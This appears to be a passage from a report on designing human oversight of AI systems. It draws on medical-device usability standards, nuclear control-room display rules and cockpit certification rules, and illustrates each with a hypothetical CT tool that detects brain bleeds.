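A low probability alone is therefore no reason to leave a scenario out, which makes sense for the CT tool. The provider knows that the tool misses about 10 bleeds a week, or 520 a year, but not how many of these the radiologists will also miss. If they miss 5%, 26 patients a year go home or wait with an unreported bleed, and if they miss 20%, 104 do. Finding this percentage is a main purpose of the test, so the provider cannot use a guess at it to decide what to test.

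All six scenarios in the table could end in death or lasting brain damage, so the provider should test them all. For a product with dozens of scenarios, the term "critical task" can help the provider choose which to test. Johner Institute explains that the FDA defines this as a task that could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care, if the user does it wrongly or not at all. IEC 62366-1 uses the term only in its informative part, which contains no requirements. The FDA's phrase "not performed at all" is useful for oversight because a busy radiologist can skip searching the unflagged scans without anyone noticing. Manufacturers can record the scenarios and the selection in one document, such as OpenRegulatory's template *List of Hazard-Related Use Scenarios*. An AI provider could add a column for the relevant Article 14 letter.

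### When the overseer follows the instructions

Since 2020, a manufacturer planning the final test has also had to define correct use for each scenario, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL. This is fairly simple for an infusion pump, where correct use means setting the dose the doctor ordered. But the trainee in the first scenario could open every image, as the software requires, look at each with reasonable care, and still miss a bleed that the tool also missed. It is unclear whether this would be a use error.

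The definition supports more than one answer. The trainee's action sounds like a use error because it led to a result that neither the provider nor the trainee wanted. But it also sounds like correct use, because the trainee followed the instructions and the tool performed within its specified sensitivity of 90%. Someone else might call the missed bleed a malfunction. IEC excludes malfunctions from use error, and excludes device failures from hazard-related use scenarios unless a use error caused them.

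The label matters because companies use it to divide the work. The data scientists report a sensitivity of 90% and consider the misses accounted for. The usability team records correct use and doesn't investigate further. Nobody then examines cases where the overseer accepts a wrong output, although human oversight is meant to prevent exactly this failure.

Two details of the current standard support a better reading. Its scope covers the risks of normal use, which includes correct use as well as use errors, so a provider cannot drop a scenario because the overseer did nothing wrong. IEC also says only that a hazard-related scenario can "often" be linked to a use error, which implies that some cannot. Johner Institute thinks that in practice almost all of them should be. That is reasonable advice for pumps, but for AI it would exclude some of the most important cases. A provider could solve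 this by adopting its own rule that errors within the model's specified accuracy count as normal behaviour of the device, and that every scenario in which the overseer fails to correct one goes on the list, whether or not the overseer followed the instructions.

Some bleeds are so faint that most radiologists would miss them without any tool, and a provider should not record each of these misses as a failure of its interface. It could compare how many bleeds radiologists find on similar scans with and without the tool. If they find fewer of the unflagged bleeds with the tool than without it, the tool is making them worse at finding the bleeds it misses.

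The standard no longer excludes clinical decision-making, so an older objection to using it for AI is out of date. IEC's record of the 2007 edition shows that its scope excluded clinical decision-making relating to the use of a device. Deciding whether to accept an AI system's diagnosis is clinical decision-making, so that edition would have excluded much of the overseer's job. The 2015 edition replaced it, and neither the newer edition's scope nor the 2020 amendment contains the exclusion. However, removing the exclusion did not by itself provide a method for dealing with these decisions, and clause 5.2 still begins with the features of the interface rather than the judgement that the overseer has to make.

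### Over-reliance, adaptation and trade-offs

In *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, Strigini and Gadala (2020) mainly criticise this focus on the interface. They reviewed IEC 62366-1, its accompanying guidance, and related standards for medical electrical equipment, including the one on alarms. They find it plausible that the standards have made patients safer, and acknowledge that the standards mention causes of use error other than the interface. But IEC 62366-1 defines usability as a characteristic of the user interface, and most of the concrete advice in the standards concerns details such as colours and the pitch of alarms. Strigini and Gadala worry that designers will solve these easier problems and overlook more dangerous ones.

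In one example from the guidance, a user disregards a warning symbol and a portable device runs out of battery power. The guidance attributes this to a symbol that did not attract enough attention, which suggests making it more conspicuous. But the user may have seen the symbol and ignored it because earlier warnings had come long before there was any danger. In that case, a more conspicuous symbol would not help and could make the problem worse. Similarly, in the second scenario for the CT tool, a bigger flag would not help a radiologist who has just dismissed three false ones.

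Strigini and Gadala also argue that the standards leave out how people adapt to a device over time. If an alarm is very reliable, its users may stop looking for dangers themselves and miss some that they would have caught without it. A single-session test, often with people who have never used the device, is unlikely to reveal this because the habit has not formed yet. At the CT tool's rate of about one bleed in 80 unflagged scans, a radiologist who reads 40 of them in a shift will see a scan with a bleed that the tool missed about every second shift, and may never find out about overlooking it. Searching less carefully saves time every day and rarely has consequences the radiologist can see. Strigini and Gadala therefore want manufacturers to study how people use the device after release, including by examining its logs.

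Their third criticism is that the standards can make usability look like something designers can simply increase, when many measures that improve it in one respect make something else worse. Under the alarm standard, designers should minimise both false alarms and missed events, although for a given detector reducing one usually increases the other. Telling users how reliable the device is can backfire, because they may start agreeing with it only about as often as it is right. A radiologist who knows that half the flags are false might dismiss roughly half of them, including some real bleeds. Good explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. A login protects a device against tampering but slows people down in an emergency, which would be a serious drawback for the stop button in the last row of the table.

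The CT tool has another such conflict. To counter over-reliance, the provider could hide the tool's result until the radiologist has recorded a first impression. But the tool also moves flagged scans to the front of the queue, so a scan's position reveals the result. The hospital would find it hard to have both faster treatment for flagged patients and an independent first reading of every scan.

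The criticism about trade-offs applies more to the usability standards than to the device rules as a whole, because ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a risk control creates new hazards. An AI provider could make this check visible by adding a column to the scenario table that lists what each measure might make worse.

Strigini and Gadala also object to how the standards treat deliberate acts. IEC 62366-1 helps manufacturers identify "abnormal use", a deliberate violation that the manufacturer can't reasonably prevent through the interface, but it doesn't cover reducing the risks of such use. Suppose a nurse widens the limits on a heart monitor because constant false alarms are distracting. The nurse knows the limits are too wide, so a manufacturer might classify this as abnormal use. Strigini and Gadala argue that the high false-alarm rate led to the decision and that the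 manufacturer can change that rate. The same argument applies to a radiologist who turns off the CT tool's notifications on a busy night. The provider should consider what this shows about the flags before treating it as misconduct. According to Emergo by UL, abnormal use still falls within the scope of ISO 14971, so a provider may not ignore it.

The amendment came out in June 2020, after this review. IEC corrected 22 issues and said it made no fundamental changes to the process. Some of the corrections help a little. The description of the use environment now includes stress, shift length and whether people work in a team, and the list of risk controls now includes training as well as warnings. But IEC left the definitions of usability and use error unchanged, so most of the criticism still applies.

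### Extensions of the process for AI

Specialists in medical devices have written or begun at least four documents to extend this analysis to AI. One is *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024), a position paper by specialists from two consultancies, Benkana Interfaces and the Johner Institute, and three manufacturers, Siemens Healthcare, Philips Healthcare and Stryker. It identifies what is special about using AI devices and goes through IEC 62366-1 step by step, with recommendations for finding, evaluating and reducing the risks. This is practical for manufacturers because they can keep their existing process. But a guide to the standard cannot change its definitions, so the dispute about what counts as a use error remains.

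Rebecca Mathias and colleagues deal more directly with over-reliance and adaptation in a guide published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026. They drew on existing standards, regulatory guidelines, the literature on AI in healthcare, and discussions with experts. According to TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), the university's account of the guide, they identified seven risks:

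- users misunderstand the output
- they trust the system too much or too little
- they adopt its recommendations uncritically (automation bias)
- they lose skills
- working with the system causes them stress
- its use spreads beyond the intended patients or purposes ("indication creep")
- they make errors after a change to the system or in a different operating mode

The list covers all six scenarios for the CT tool, including the wrongly dismissed flag, which is a case of too little trust. It adds loss of skills, which no single scenario can show because it happens over months or years.

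The guide's seven recommendations include defining the users, the context and the division of tasks, making results easy to understand, fitting the system into existing work, and providing training and a fallback for when the system fails. Mathias and colleagues also recommend that manufacturers monitor how people use the system after release, which Strigini and Gadala had asked for, and tell users about changes. The recommendations are kept general to fit many kinds of device, and a provider still has to turn them into scenarios. The team plans to test them on actual devices next, so there is not yet evidence that following the guide prevents errors.

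ISO/TS 24971-2 addresses the problem through risk management. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), working with IEC, published it in June 2026 as guidance on applying ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning. The final draft, put to a vote of ISO and IEC members in autumn 2025, covers risks from data, bias, training and retraining. Its annexes give examples of hazards, help with identifying features that affect safety, and advice on devices that act with some autonomy. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) notes that the specification builds on American guidance from 2023 and adds no requirements to ISO 14971. The specification can help a provider treat a wrong output as a hazard and trace it to a possible harm, even when nothing is broken. That closes part of the gap between the data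 scientists and the usability team, but someone still has to work out what the overseer will do with the wrong output.

The specification does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI, whose possible errors are also the hardest to list. A tool that drafts a radiologist's whole report can leave out a finding, invent one, put it on the wrong side of the head or describe it with too much confidence, and any of these mistakes can appear in an otherwise accurate paragraph. A provider of such a tool can still use clauses 5.2 to 5.5, but its list of scenarios will be much less complete than for a tool that only raises flags.

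The fourth document, IEC TS 62366-3, will be the official guide to IEC 62366-1 for AI. The purpose stated in IEC's proposal closely resembles that of the 2024 position paper. The latest recorded stage is a committee draft, an early version for national committees to comment on. The German project entry for IEC's draft is dated 3 August 2026. Under the proposal, the document would contain no requirements and is not intended for regulatory purposes. Even after its publication, a manufacturer could therefore follow IEC 62366-1 without using the guide, which could explain the definition of use error but not replace it.

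Changing the definition would require an amendment or a new edition of IEC 62366-1. IEC (2020) gives 2026 as the stability date of the current text, after which the responsible committee can confirm, amend, replace or withdraw it. A short addition would settle the question, such as a note that accepting a wrong output within the device's specified accuracy counts as a use error for the purposes of the analysis, even when the user followed the instructions.

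## Showing the overseer what the system is doing: control rooms

Overseers can correct only the errors they can see or infer. Control-room designers have long experience with this problem, because operators cannot look inside a running reactor and depend on instruments to know its state. The radiologists who use the CT tool can at least look at the scan itself, but they cannot see how the tool reached its result or whether its performance is getting worse.

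### From tasks to displays

Control-room designers start from the operator's tasks rather than from whatever data the machine produces. For each task in the task analysis, they list the questions the operator must answer, work out what information would answer them, and only then choose a display. ISO 11064, the seven-part international standard for control centres, follows the same order, as does the NRC programme model described earlier. Someone checking a flag from the CT tool, for example, needs to know where the suspected blood is, whether it was there on an earlier scan, and whether the tool usually reads this kind of scan well, none of which a list of raw scores would show.

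One of the most detailed public collections of display rules is the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), known as NUREG-0700. The NRC's reviewers use it to assess control rooms, although they can accept a design that departs from it. Several of its rules apply to AI with little change:

- Operators should be able to see the overall status at a glance, without opening other screens. This matters most for very reliable automation, because people rarely investigate it.
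- The display should show the normal value next to the current one.
- Users should not have to convert or calculate anything to make a reading useful.
- Displays should not react to normal random variation.
- A lit indicator should convey status, never an unlit one.

The CT tool breaks the last rule whenever it leaves a scan unflagged, because a missing flag could mean that the tool found nothing, has not analysed the scan yet, or has crashed.

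Displays also run from overview to detail. The NRC recommends an overview with links to detailed screens, and a signal that tells users to return to the overview when something important changes while they are looking at the details. For process plants, the American standard ISA-101 and the international standard based on it, IEC 63303, arrange screens in levels. The top level covers everything the operator is responsible for, and the lower levels narrow to a single process unit, then a piece of equipment, then its diagnostics. Operators need the overview because a computer screen shows only part of the plant at a time, and they can lose track of the rest when they concentrate on a local problem. Similarly, a radiologist absorbed in one scan may not notice that the tool stopped analysing new ones an hour ago.

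### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and the reactor shut itself down, all as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

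Engineers had added a control-room light for this valve after it stuck open about a year earlier. They had connected the light to the command rather than to the valve, so it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979). The operators believed the valve had closed and did not heed other signs that it was open.

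One of those signs was the temperature of the pipe that drained the valve. It reached 285°F (about 140°C), and under a plant procedure, 200°F was a sign of an open valve. But a small leak had kept the pipe at nearly 200°F before the accident, and the shift supervisor attributed the higher reading to leftover heat. An independent instrument is of limited use if its normal and emergency readings look much alike.

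A high water level in one tank also misled the operators, who thought the whole system had too much water and cut the flow from the emergency pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if they had not done this. It also blamed poor training, inadequate procedures and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident.

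After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC called for plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room, according to its *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. One method was to detect the noise of escaping steam, which is far louder than a tightly shut valve. EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, evaluated sensors that do this from the outside of a valve or a nearby pipe. Such a sensor detects the steam whatever command the valve has received. *Three Mile Island Incident Summary*, from the British-based Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), says that a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy". NUREG-0700 gives the general rule that displays should show the actual status of equipment when the task requires it, and make clear whether a reading shows the actual status or only the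 command.

For AI, the rule is to display the actual state, as measured by a source independent of the system being overseen. Some parts of an AI product can follow this rule easily. After a radiologist presses the stop button, the screen should show "stopped" only when the queue software confirms that the scans are back in order of arrival. It should show whether the emergency team has confirmed a call, not just whether someone sent a message. If an AI agent reports that it has paid an invoice, the overseer's display should take the payment status from the bank's records.

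### What a confidence score can show

The rule is much harder to apply to the tool's main output. A pressure gauge has its own sensor and works even if the controller fails. The CT tool's score comes from the same calculation as its flag, so if the model misclassifies a thin bleed as bone, the score will be low and the flag will be missing. Displaying "98% likely clear" therefore doesn't give the radiologist an independent check.

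Explanations have the same weakness. The CT tool can mark the region that contributed most to its score, which helps a radiologist check a flag quickly, but it marks nothing for a bleed it has missed. A language model's written explanation of its answer is another output of the same model and can contain the same error.

A score is still useful if it is well calibrated. To check its calibration, the provider sorts test scans into groups with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share that show a bleed. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap across the groups, weighted by the number of scans in each:

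expected calibration error = Σ (scans in group ÷ all scans) × |average score − observed share|

Suppose 100 test scans have scores of about 0.7, and 55 of them show a bleed. If the scores were accurate, between 61 and 79 of the scans would usually show one. The tool is therefore probably overconfident at scores near 0.7, and the provider should correct the scores before displaying them.

Good calibration does not make a tool good at its job. If 10% of patients have a bleed, a tool that gave every scan a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated and useless. Calibration can also fail when the tool moves to another site. Suppose the provider calibrated it where 10% of scans show a bleed, and a clinic then uses it where only 2% do. If the bleeds and the healthy scans look the same in both places, the correct probability follows from the odds:

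new odds = old odds × (odds of a bleed at the clinic ÷ odds of a bleed in the calibration data)

A score of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. The odds of a bleed before reading the scan are 2 ÷ 98 at the clinic and 10 ÷ 90 in the calibration data. Multiplying 2.33 by the clinic odds and dividing by the calibration odds gives 0.43, a probability of 30%, but the screen would still show 70%. The provider can correct this once it knows how common bleeds are at the clinic, which it has to learn from diagnoses and not from the tool's flags.

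### Nuclear guidance on AI

NRC guidelines already recommend that software for helping operators diagnose problems show how certain its analysis is and why, and alert the user when a problem is beyond its capabilities. Both recommendations come from a 1994 document and assume a program built from written rules, whose designers can list the exceptions. A learned model has no such list, and it can assign high confidence to its analysis of a scan unlike any it was trained on.

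Regulators have since begun to work on AI. In September 2024, the US, Canadian and British nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a paper of guiding principles. The NRC says that a month later it completed a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It found them generally sufficient for AI but identified areas that might need clarification or more guidance. In its account of the guides, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International lists training and human factors engineering among the gaps. The NRC is also working with French and German organisations on a framework for language-processing tools used in regulation, such as those that classify reports of events at plants.

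More specific work on operators is at an early stage. The programme of the NRC's 2026 conference included a talk on human factors and AI in plant operations, in the session *Me, Myself, and AI*. Bye's *AI and Operational Boundaries*, written after that conference, still leaves open whether AI can be part of the control loop, and of which loop. None of these documents gives display rules for learned systems as detailed as those in NUREG-0700, so a provider has to look to experiments.

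### Experiments on uncertainty and explanations

People who oversee AI often ask to see its reasoning. In the grading workshops described earlier, Faas and colleagues found that participants wanted to understand what the AI could do and how it made decisions. Some preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak instead of checking every answer. But a display that people want does not necessarily help them catch more errors.

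Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. With the model's ordinary explanations, participants overestimated its accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, participants became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but only to the extent that this confidence predicted whether an answer was correct.

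*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested explanations more directly in an experiment with 308 people answering factual questions. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. The finding on sources fits the lesson of the relief-valve light, because a source gives people something outside the model to check.

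Neither study involved radiologists. An older experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), did test 457 clinicians on written cases with chest X-rays. Their diagnostic accuracy without AI was 73%. It fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and by 9.1 points when the model also displayed image-based explanations. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance, even though some explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the image.

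These results support showing calibrated uncertainty, but they give little reason to rely on explanations as a safeguard. They also provide little evidence about missed bleeds. Even if every score is calibrated, displaying low scores will at best direct the radiologist to the borderline cases among the unflagged scans.

### Independent indicators

The NRC describes two methods nuclear plants use to check instrument readings. One compares several sensors that measure the same thing, and the other compares a reading with a value calculated from known physical relationships. The display then labels the data as valid, invalid or, if no check was possible, unvalidated. The provider of an AI that looks for bleeding on head scans has to combine several weaker checks, because no physical law predicts how much blood a scan should show.

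The simplest checks are on the input. Before the model runs, ordinary software can verify that the scan shows a head, the patient is an adult, no images are missing and blur is within limits, so these checks don't depend on the model's judgement. They can reveal why an output is unreliable, but they cannot detect a bleed the model misses on a technically perfect scan.

A test for unfamiliar inputs measures how much a scan differs from the training data, so it may pick up a new scanner or unusual anatomy that nobody wrote a rule for. But the model may read an unfamiliar scan correctly or miss a thin bleed on one that looks familiar. The test is also only partly independent of the model if it uses the model's internal representation of the scan, because it may miss the same features the model ignores.

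A second method could be another model, a simpler program or a second radiologist. When two methods disagree, at least one is wrong, and the overseer learns this while there is still time to act. Agreement is harder to interpret because both methods can make the same mistake. If two models each missed 10% of bleeds and their errors were unrelated, both would miss the same bleed only about once a week. But models trained on similar scans tend to miss the same bleeds. If the second model caught only 4 of the first one's 10 misses, both would miss the other 6, and with a specificity of 90% the second might also wrongly flag about 81 of the 810 healthy scans that the first had not flagged. Before displaying "both models agree", the provider should measure how many of the first model's misses the second one catches.

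Outcome data are the closest equivalent to a reading of the valve's actual position. Follow-up scans, surgical records and later diagnoses can show whether a patient had a bleed. But these data arrive days or weeks later, too late to help that patient, and they leave out people who went to another hospital.

The tool influences the radiologists' signed reports, so using them as a faster substitute can make the tool look better than it is. Suppose it flags 90 of 100 bleeds and the radiologists find 8 of the other 10. The reports then contain 98 bleeds, and the tool appears to have caught 92% of them instead of 90%. If the radiologists stopped searching unflagged scans, the reports would contain only the 90 flagged bleeds, and the tool would appear to have caught every bleed. The error therefore grows as radiologists rely more on the tool. To avoid it, the hospital needs some readings by people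 who have not seen the tool's result.

Breaking the same outcome data down by subgroup can reveal failures that an average hides. The tool could catch 76 of 80 bleeds on newer scanners (95%) but only 14 of 20 on an older one (70%), and still have an overall sensitivity of 90%. With only 20 bleeds, though, the true figure for the older scanner could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%. The method also works only for groups that the hospital records, so it would miss poor performance on patients with a certain skull shape if nobody noted skull shape.

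### An overview-to-detail display for the CT tool

The table sketches how a provider could arrange these indicators, using four levels like those in process plants.

| Level | What it shows | Main user |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overview, always visible | Whether the tool is running; scans received and analysed today; share flagged, with its usual range; longest wait | Every radiologist on shift |
| 2. Reading queue | For each scan: "flagged", "no flag, not yet read", "waiting for analysis" or "not analysed", with the reason and the time waited | The radiologist choosing the next scan |
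| 3. Single scan | An outline of the suspect region; "about 3 in 10 scans like this show a bleed"; failed input checks; an unfamiliarity warning; the earlier scan | The radiologist reading it |
| 4. Long-term performance | Audited misses, calibration, results by scanner and age group, and software versions, with the number of cases behind each figure | Senior radiologists and safety staff |

The counts of scans received and analysed should come from the hospital's image archive and queue software, so the overview still works if the tool fails. Level 4 is separate because a trainee at 3 a.m. doesn't need a calibration chart, and every extra item distracts from the scan. But if the audit finds a serious problem on one scanner, a warning should appear at level 3 on every scan from that machine.

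The overview would quickly reveal some faults. The tool normally flags about 18% of scans. With about 143 scans a day, the daily share would usually vary by chance between 12% and 24%. If a scanner change caused the tool to flag 60%, the radiologist would see that something was wrong.

A rise in missed bleeds would be much less visible. If the tool began to miss 20 bleeds a week instead of 10, the weekly number of flags would fall only from 180 to 170, well within normal variation. Every indicator on the overview could look normal, so the hospital would need the audited results at level 4 to discover the increase.

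## Making AI behaviour predictable and open to intervention: cockpits

An overseer who wants to step in at the right moment has to know what the system is doing and anticipate what it will do next. This became harder for pilots as autopilots gained more *modes*, settings that change how the automation behaves or what a control means. In what engineers call mode confusion, pilots think the autopilot is in one mode when it is in another, so they expect the wrong behaviour from it.

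### The descent towards Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was descending towards Strasbourg on autopilot. Pilots set the descent with a single knob, which controlled either the angle of the flight path or the vertical speed, depending on the mode. The window above the knob showed "-3.3" for a descent of 3.3 degrees in angle mode and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet a minute in vertical-speed mode. At 3.3 degrees, the aircraft would have descended at roughly 800 feet a minute. It descended at about 3,300 instead and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

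The French investigators could not establish exactly what the crew had done, but thought the crew had most likely confused the two modes or set a wrong value. If the crew confused the modes, the autopilot carried out its instructions correctly. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed in four digits, which is hard to mistake for an angle.

### What the cockpit rule requires

In 2007 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added CS 25.1302, a general rule on designs that lead crews into error, to its specifications for large aeroplanes. The official guidance, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, says that some automated systems had contributed to accidents because they were too complex or changed mode in ways crews did not expect. One of its examples is a selector that can set either vertical speed or flight path angle. The United States adopted an almost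 identical rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, in 2013. The US Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* says the aims were to reduce design-related errors, help crews detect and manage those that remain, and remove differences between national standards.

Both rules cover equipment that pilots use from their seats and assume that the pilots are qualified and trained. The table compares the requirements with Article 14(4) of the AI Act.

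| CS 25.1302 | Cockpit example | Closest point in Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The crew has the controls and information that its tasks need. | A crew choosing another airport can see the weather there and the fuel left. | (a), (d), (e) |
| (b)(1) These are clear, unambiguous and suitably precise. | A vertical speed does not look like an angle. | (c) |
| (b)(2) The crew can reach and use them as quickly and as often as the task demands. | An urgent control is not three menus deep. | (e), in part |
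| (b)(3) The crew can see the effects of its own actions where safety requires it. | After a pilot selects a mode, the display shows which mode is active. | None |
| (c)(1) Behaviour relevant to the crew is predictable and unambiguous. | The autopilot announces any mode change that the crew did not command. | (a), in part |
| (c)(2) The crew can intervene in a manner suited to the task. | A pilot can change a target, choose another mode or fly manually. | (d), (e) |
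| (d) The crew can manage errors that designers can reasonably expect. | A pilot can undo a wrong entry. | None |

The most important difference concerns predictability. Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers understand the system, whereas CS 25.1302 requires the manufacturer to build a system whose behaviour pilots can understand. EASA's guidance says that regulators used to accept designs known to cause errors if training was supposed to compensate, and that this is often inappropriate. An AI provider could not satisfy such a rule by putting a long list of the model's oddities in the manual.

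Article 14(4) also treats the overseer as someone who corrects errors. Apart from automation bias, it barely considers the errors an overseer may make. Under CS 25.1302(d), a manufacturer can let pilots detect and undo an error, make its effects obvious while the aircraft can still land safely, or discourage or block it with guards, confirmations and error-tolerant software. EASA prefers these options roughly in that order, whereas the medical standard's first choice is to design the danger out. One likely reason for the difference is that a pilot may have to do something unusual in an emergency. EASA warns against putting so many guards on an engine's shutdown control that the crew cannot use it in time. The same applies to an AI system's stop button, since one confirmation may prevent an accidental stop but three could make the button useless.

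CS 25.1302 does not mention automation bias, which point (b) of Article 14(4) covers. The cockpit rule suggests giving users more ways to intervene than dismissing one output or stopping everything. For instance, a radiologist using the CT tool might want to ignore all flags from one scanner until an engineer has checked it.

### How a manufacturer shows compliance

The manufacturer must show that each piece of equipment meets the rule, alone and with the rest of the cockpit. The manufacturer first states what each feature is for and what pilots will do with it. A purpose such as "enhance situation awareness" is not specific enough, because many different displays do that in different ways. The manufacturer then assesses how new, complex and interconnected each feature is, and agrees with EASA on which ones need extra scrutiny. It lists the requirements in a matrix and proposes evidence for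 each.

The evidence can be a statement of similarity to an approved design, a design description, an engineering analysis, or trials with pilots. EASA does not accept analysis alone for a new way of managing displays and expects the manufacturer to simulate typical flights. It also warns that there is no validated method for reliably predicting how likely a crew error is. US manufacturers can use the method in the FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), which also includes a step-by-step approach to planning this work.

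An AI provider should be wary of relying on a statement of similarity, because a similar interface is weak evidence of similar behaviour. A new version of the CT tool could have exactly the same screen as the old one and still flag different scans.

EASA's guidance on system behaviour excludes automatic systems that need little or no interaction, such as engine controllers, because other rules cover them. A similar exclusion could matter for AI, because a provider might regard the CT tool's queue ordering as a background function even though it affects which patient the radiologist sees next.

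### Testing the predictability requirement on a learned system

EASA uses "predictable" to mean that pilots know enough about what the system will do in foreseeable circumstances to operate it safely. They do not need to know its internal logic. An opaque model could therefore meet the requirement in principle, provided its users could learn what to expect from it without knowing how it works internally.

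This is difficult with the CT tool. Suppose the threshold for a flag is a score of 0.25. A patient whose head tilts slightly between two scans might score 0.26 on the first and 0.24 on the second, and the flag would disappear although the bleed had not changed. Autopilots have thresholds too, but pilots can learn where they are and watch a speed or altitude approach them. The radiologist cannot see from a scan how close it is to the threshold. A generative tool that drafts reports can give different answers to identical inputs, because such software often picks words partly at random. The provider can usually turn off the randomness, but small differences in the input may still change the answer.

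Updates cause a different problem, because a version that is better overall can still fail on cases the old one handled. Suppose a new version raises the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 93%. Each week, it might catch 8 of the 10 bleeds that the old version would have missed, but miss 5 that the old version would have caught. Radiologists who had learned where they could rely on the old version would now be wrong about some of those scans.

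### Possible repairs and their costs

One fix is to restrict the model to a defined operating domain, the conditions in which the provider designed it to work. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA calls for defining a domain for the whole system and a more detailed one for the model, and for monitoring whether inputs stay within limits. The CT tool could enforce such a domain with the input checks described earlier and a list of approved scanners.

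The hospital would lose the tool's help on the excluded scans, which may be the difficult ones. If 15% of scans fell outside the domain, that would be 150 a week. Testing the whole domain would also take a lot of work, because ten conditions with three ranges each give 59,049 combinations, more than the number of scans the hospital does in a year.

The provider can also set fixed limits on what the model can do, whatever its input. Boeing did this when it redesigned MCAS after the 737 MAX crashes, so that the system could push the nose down only once per event. The queue software could let the CT tool move at most ten waiting scans ahead of the others. If the tool began to flag nearly everything, the queue would still be usable. But after a major road accident, an eleventh patient with a real bleed would wait behind people without one.

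A third repair is to surround the model with conventional software. EASA's paper suggests monitoring the AI's output during use, and disabling the AI and switching to a traditional backup if the output is unacceptable. This would suit a camera-based landing aid, because ordinary software could compare its position estimate with satellite navigation. The manufacturer has to build and test the monitor and the backup as well as the model, and the monitor will sometimes switch off a model that was right. The CT tool's queue has a simple backup, because scans can go back to being read in order of arrival. Bleed detection has no such backup, because a hospital with a conventional program that could reliably check the model's answers would hardly need the model.

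Finally, the provider can help radiologists predict when to trust the tool, rather than try to make each output predictable. They might learn that it is dependable on sharp images from newer scanners and weak on images blurred by movement. These conditions must be visible before anyone knows the diagnosis. Telling radiologists that the tool is weak on thin bleeds helps little with an unflagged scan, because they don't know whether there is a thin bleed to find.

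Such statements require many test cases. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points either way, the provider needs about 140 bleeds in each category. If a category makes up 5% of the hospital's bleeds, collecting that many would take 28 weeks, and the provider would have to check the results again after an update.

This is probably the most useful fix for the radiologists, because bounds and monitors limit the damage from a surprising output but don't make it easier to predict. It still provides a weaker kind of predictability than CS 25.1302 calls for. Under EASA's guidance, crews should be able to know what a system is doing and why, whereas the radiologists would know only when to be suspicious.

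### EASA's levels of AI and human-factors objectives

The 2024 concept paper (Issue 02) is guidance rather than law. It builds on CS 25.1302 and adds objectives that depend on how much the AI does.

| Level | What the AI does | EASA's example | Human-factors guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what people perceive or know | Better display of nearby traffic | Existing rules, such as CS 25.1302 |
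| 1B | Helps people choose a decision or action | Suggesting the best diversion | Adds objectives for explanations |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of work | Configuring the aircraft for an approach | Adds objectives for teamwork, errors and failures |
| 2B | Works jointly with a person and can reassign tasks during use | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Adds objectives for shared awareness and negotiation |
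| 3A, 3B | Acts on its own, with a person who can override it (3A) or with none (3B) | One person managing several drones (3A) | Left to later guidance |

At Level 2, the person keeps full oversight and can override the system at any time. One product can have features at several levels. The CT tool's flags belong at Level 1 because the radiologist decides what to do about them. But the tool also reorders the queue without the radiologist's approval, which is closer to Level 2A. It therefore makes sense for a provider to classify each feature separately.

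EASA's objectives call for explanations that are clear, valid, relevant to the task and no more detailed than the person has time to absorb. EASA also says that an AI system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew before doing so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may not help in real time and can come afterwards. The system should also warn people about unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act.

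EASA expects AI to change the errors people make. People may think the AI is doing a task that is actually theirs, or approve the wrong action by mistake because they have to approve so many. CS 25.1302(d) excludes errors of manual flying skill, but EASA expects slips to become more important as people spend more time acknowledging outputs and approving actions.

Some of the Level 2B objectives are much more ambitious: the AI should detect poor decisions by the person in urgent situations, argue for better solutions, and recognise when its own output is inappropriate. The AI would then be checking the person who is meant to oversee it. If the AI is wrong, a persuasive argument could lead the person to accept its mistake, since explanations led people to rely more on wrong answers in the experiments described earlier. EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet all its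 objectives.

Another objective is for applicants to ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating over-reliance", which no applicant could prove. By November 2025, EASA had moved over-reliance from the ethics objectives to human factors in slides on its new rules. It fits better there because designers can measure and reduce it.

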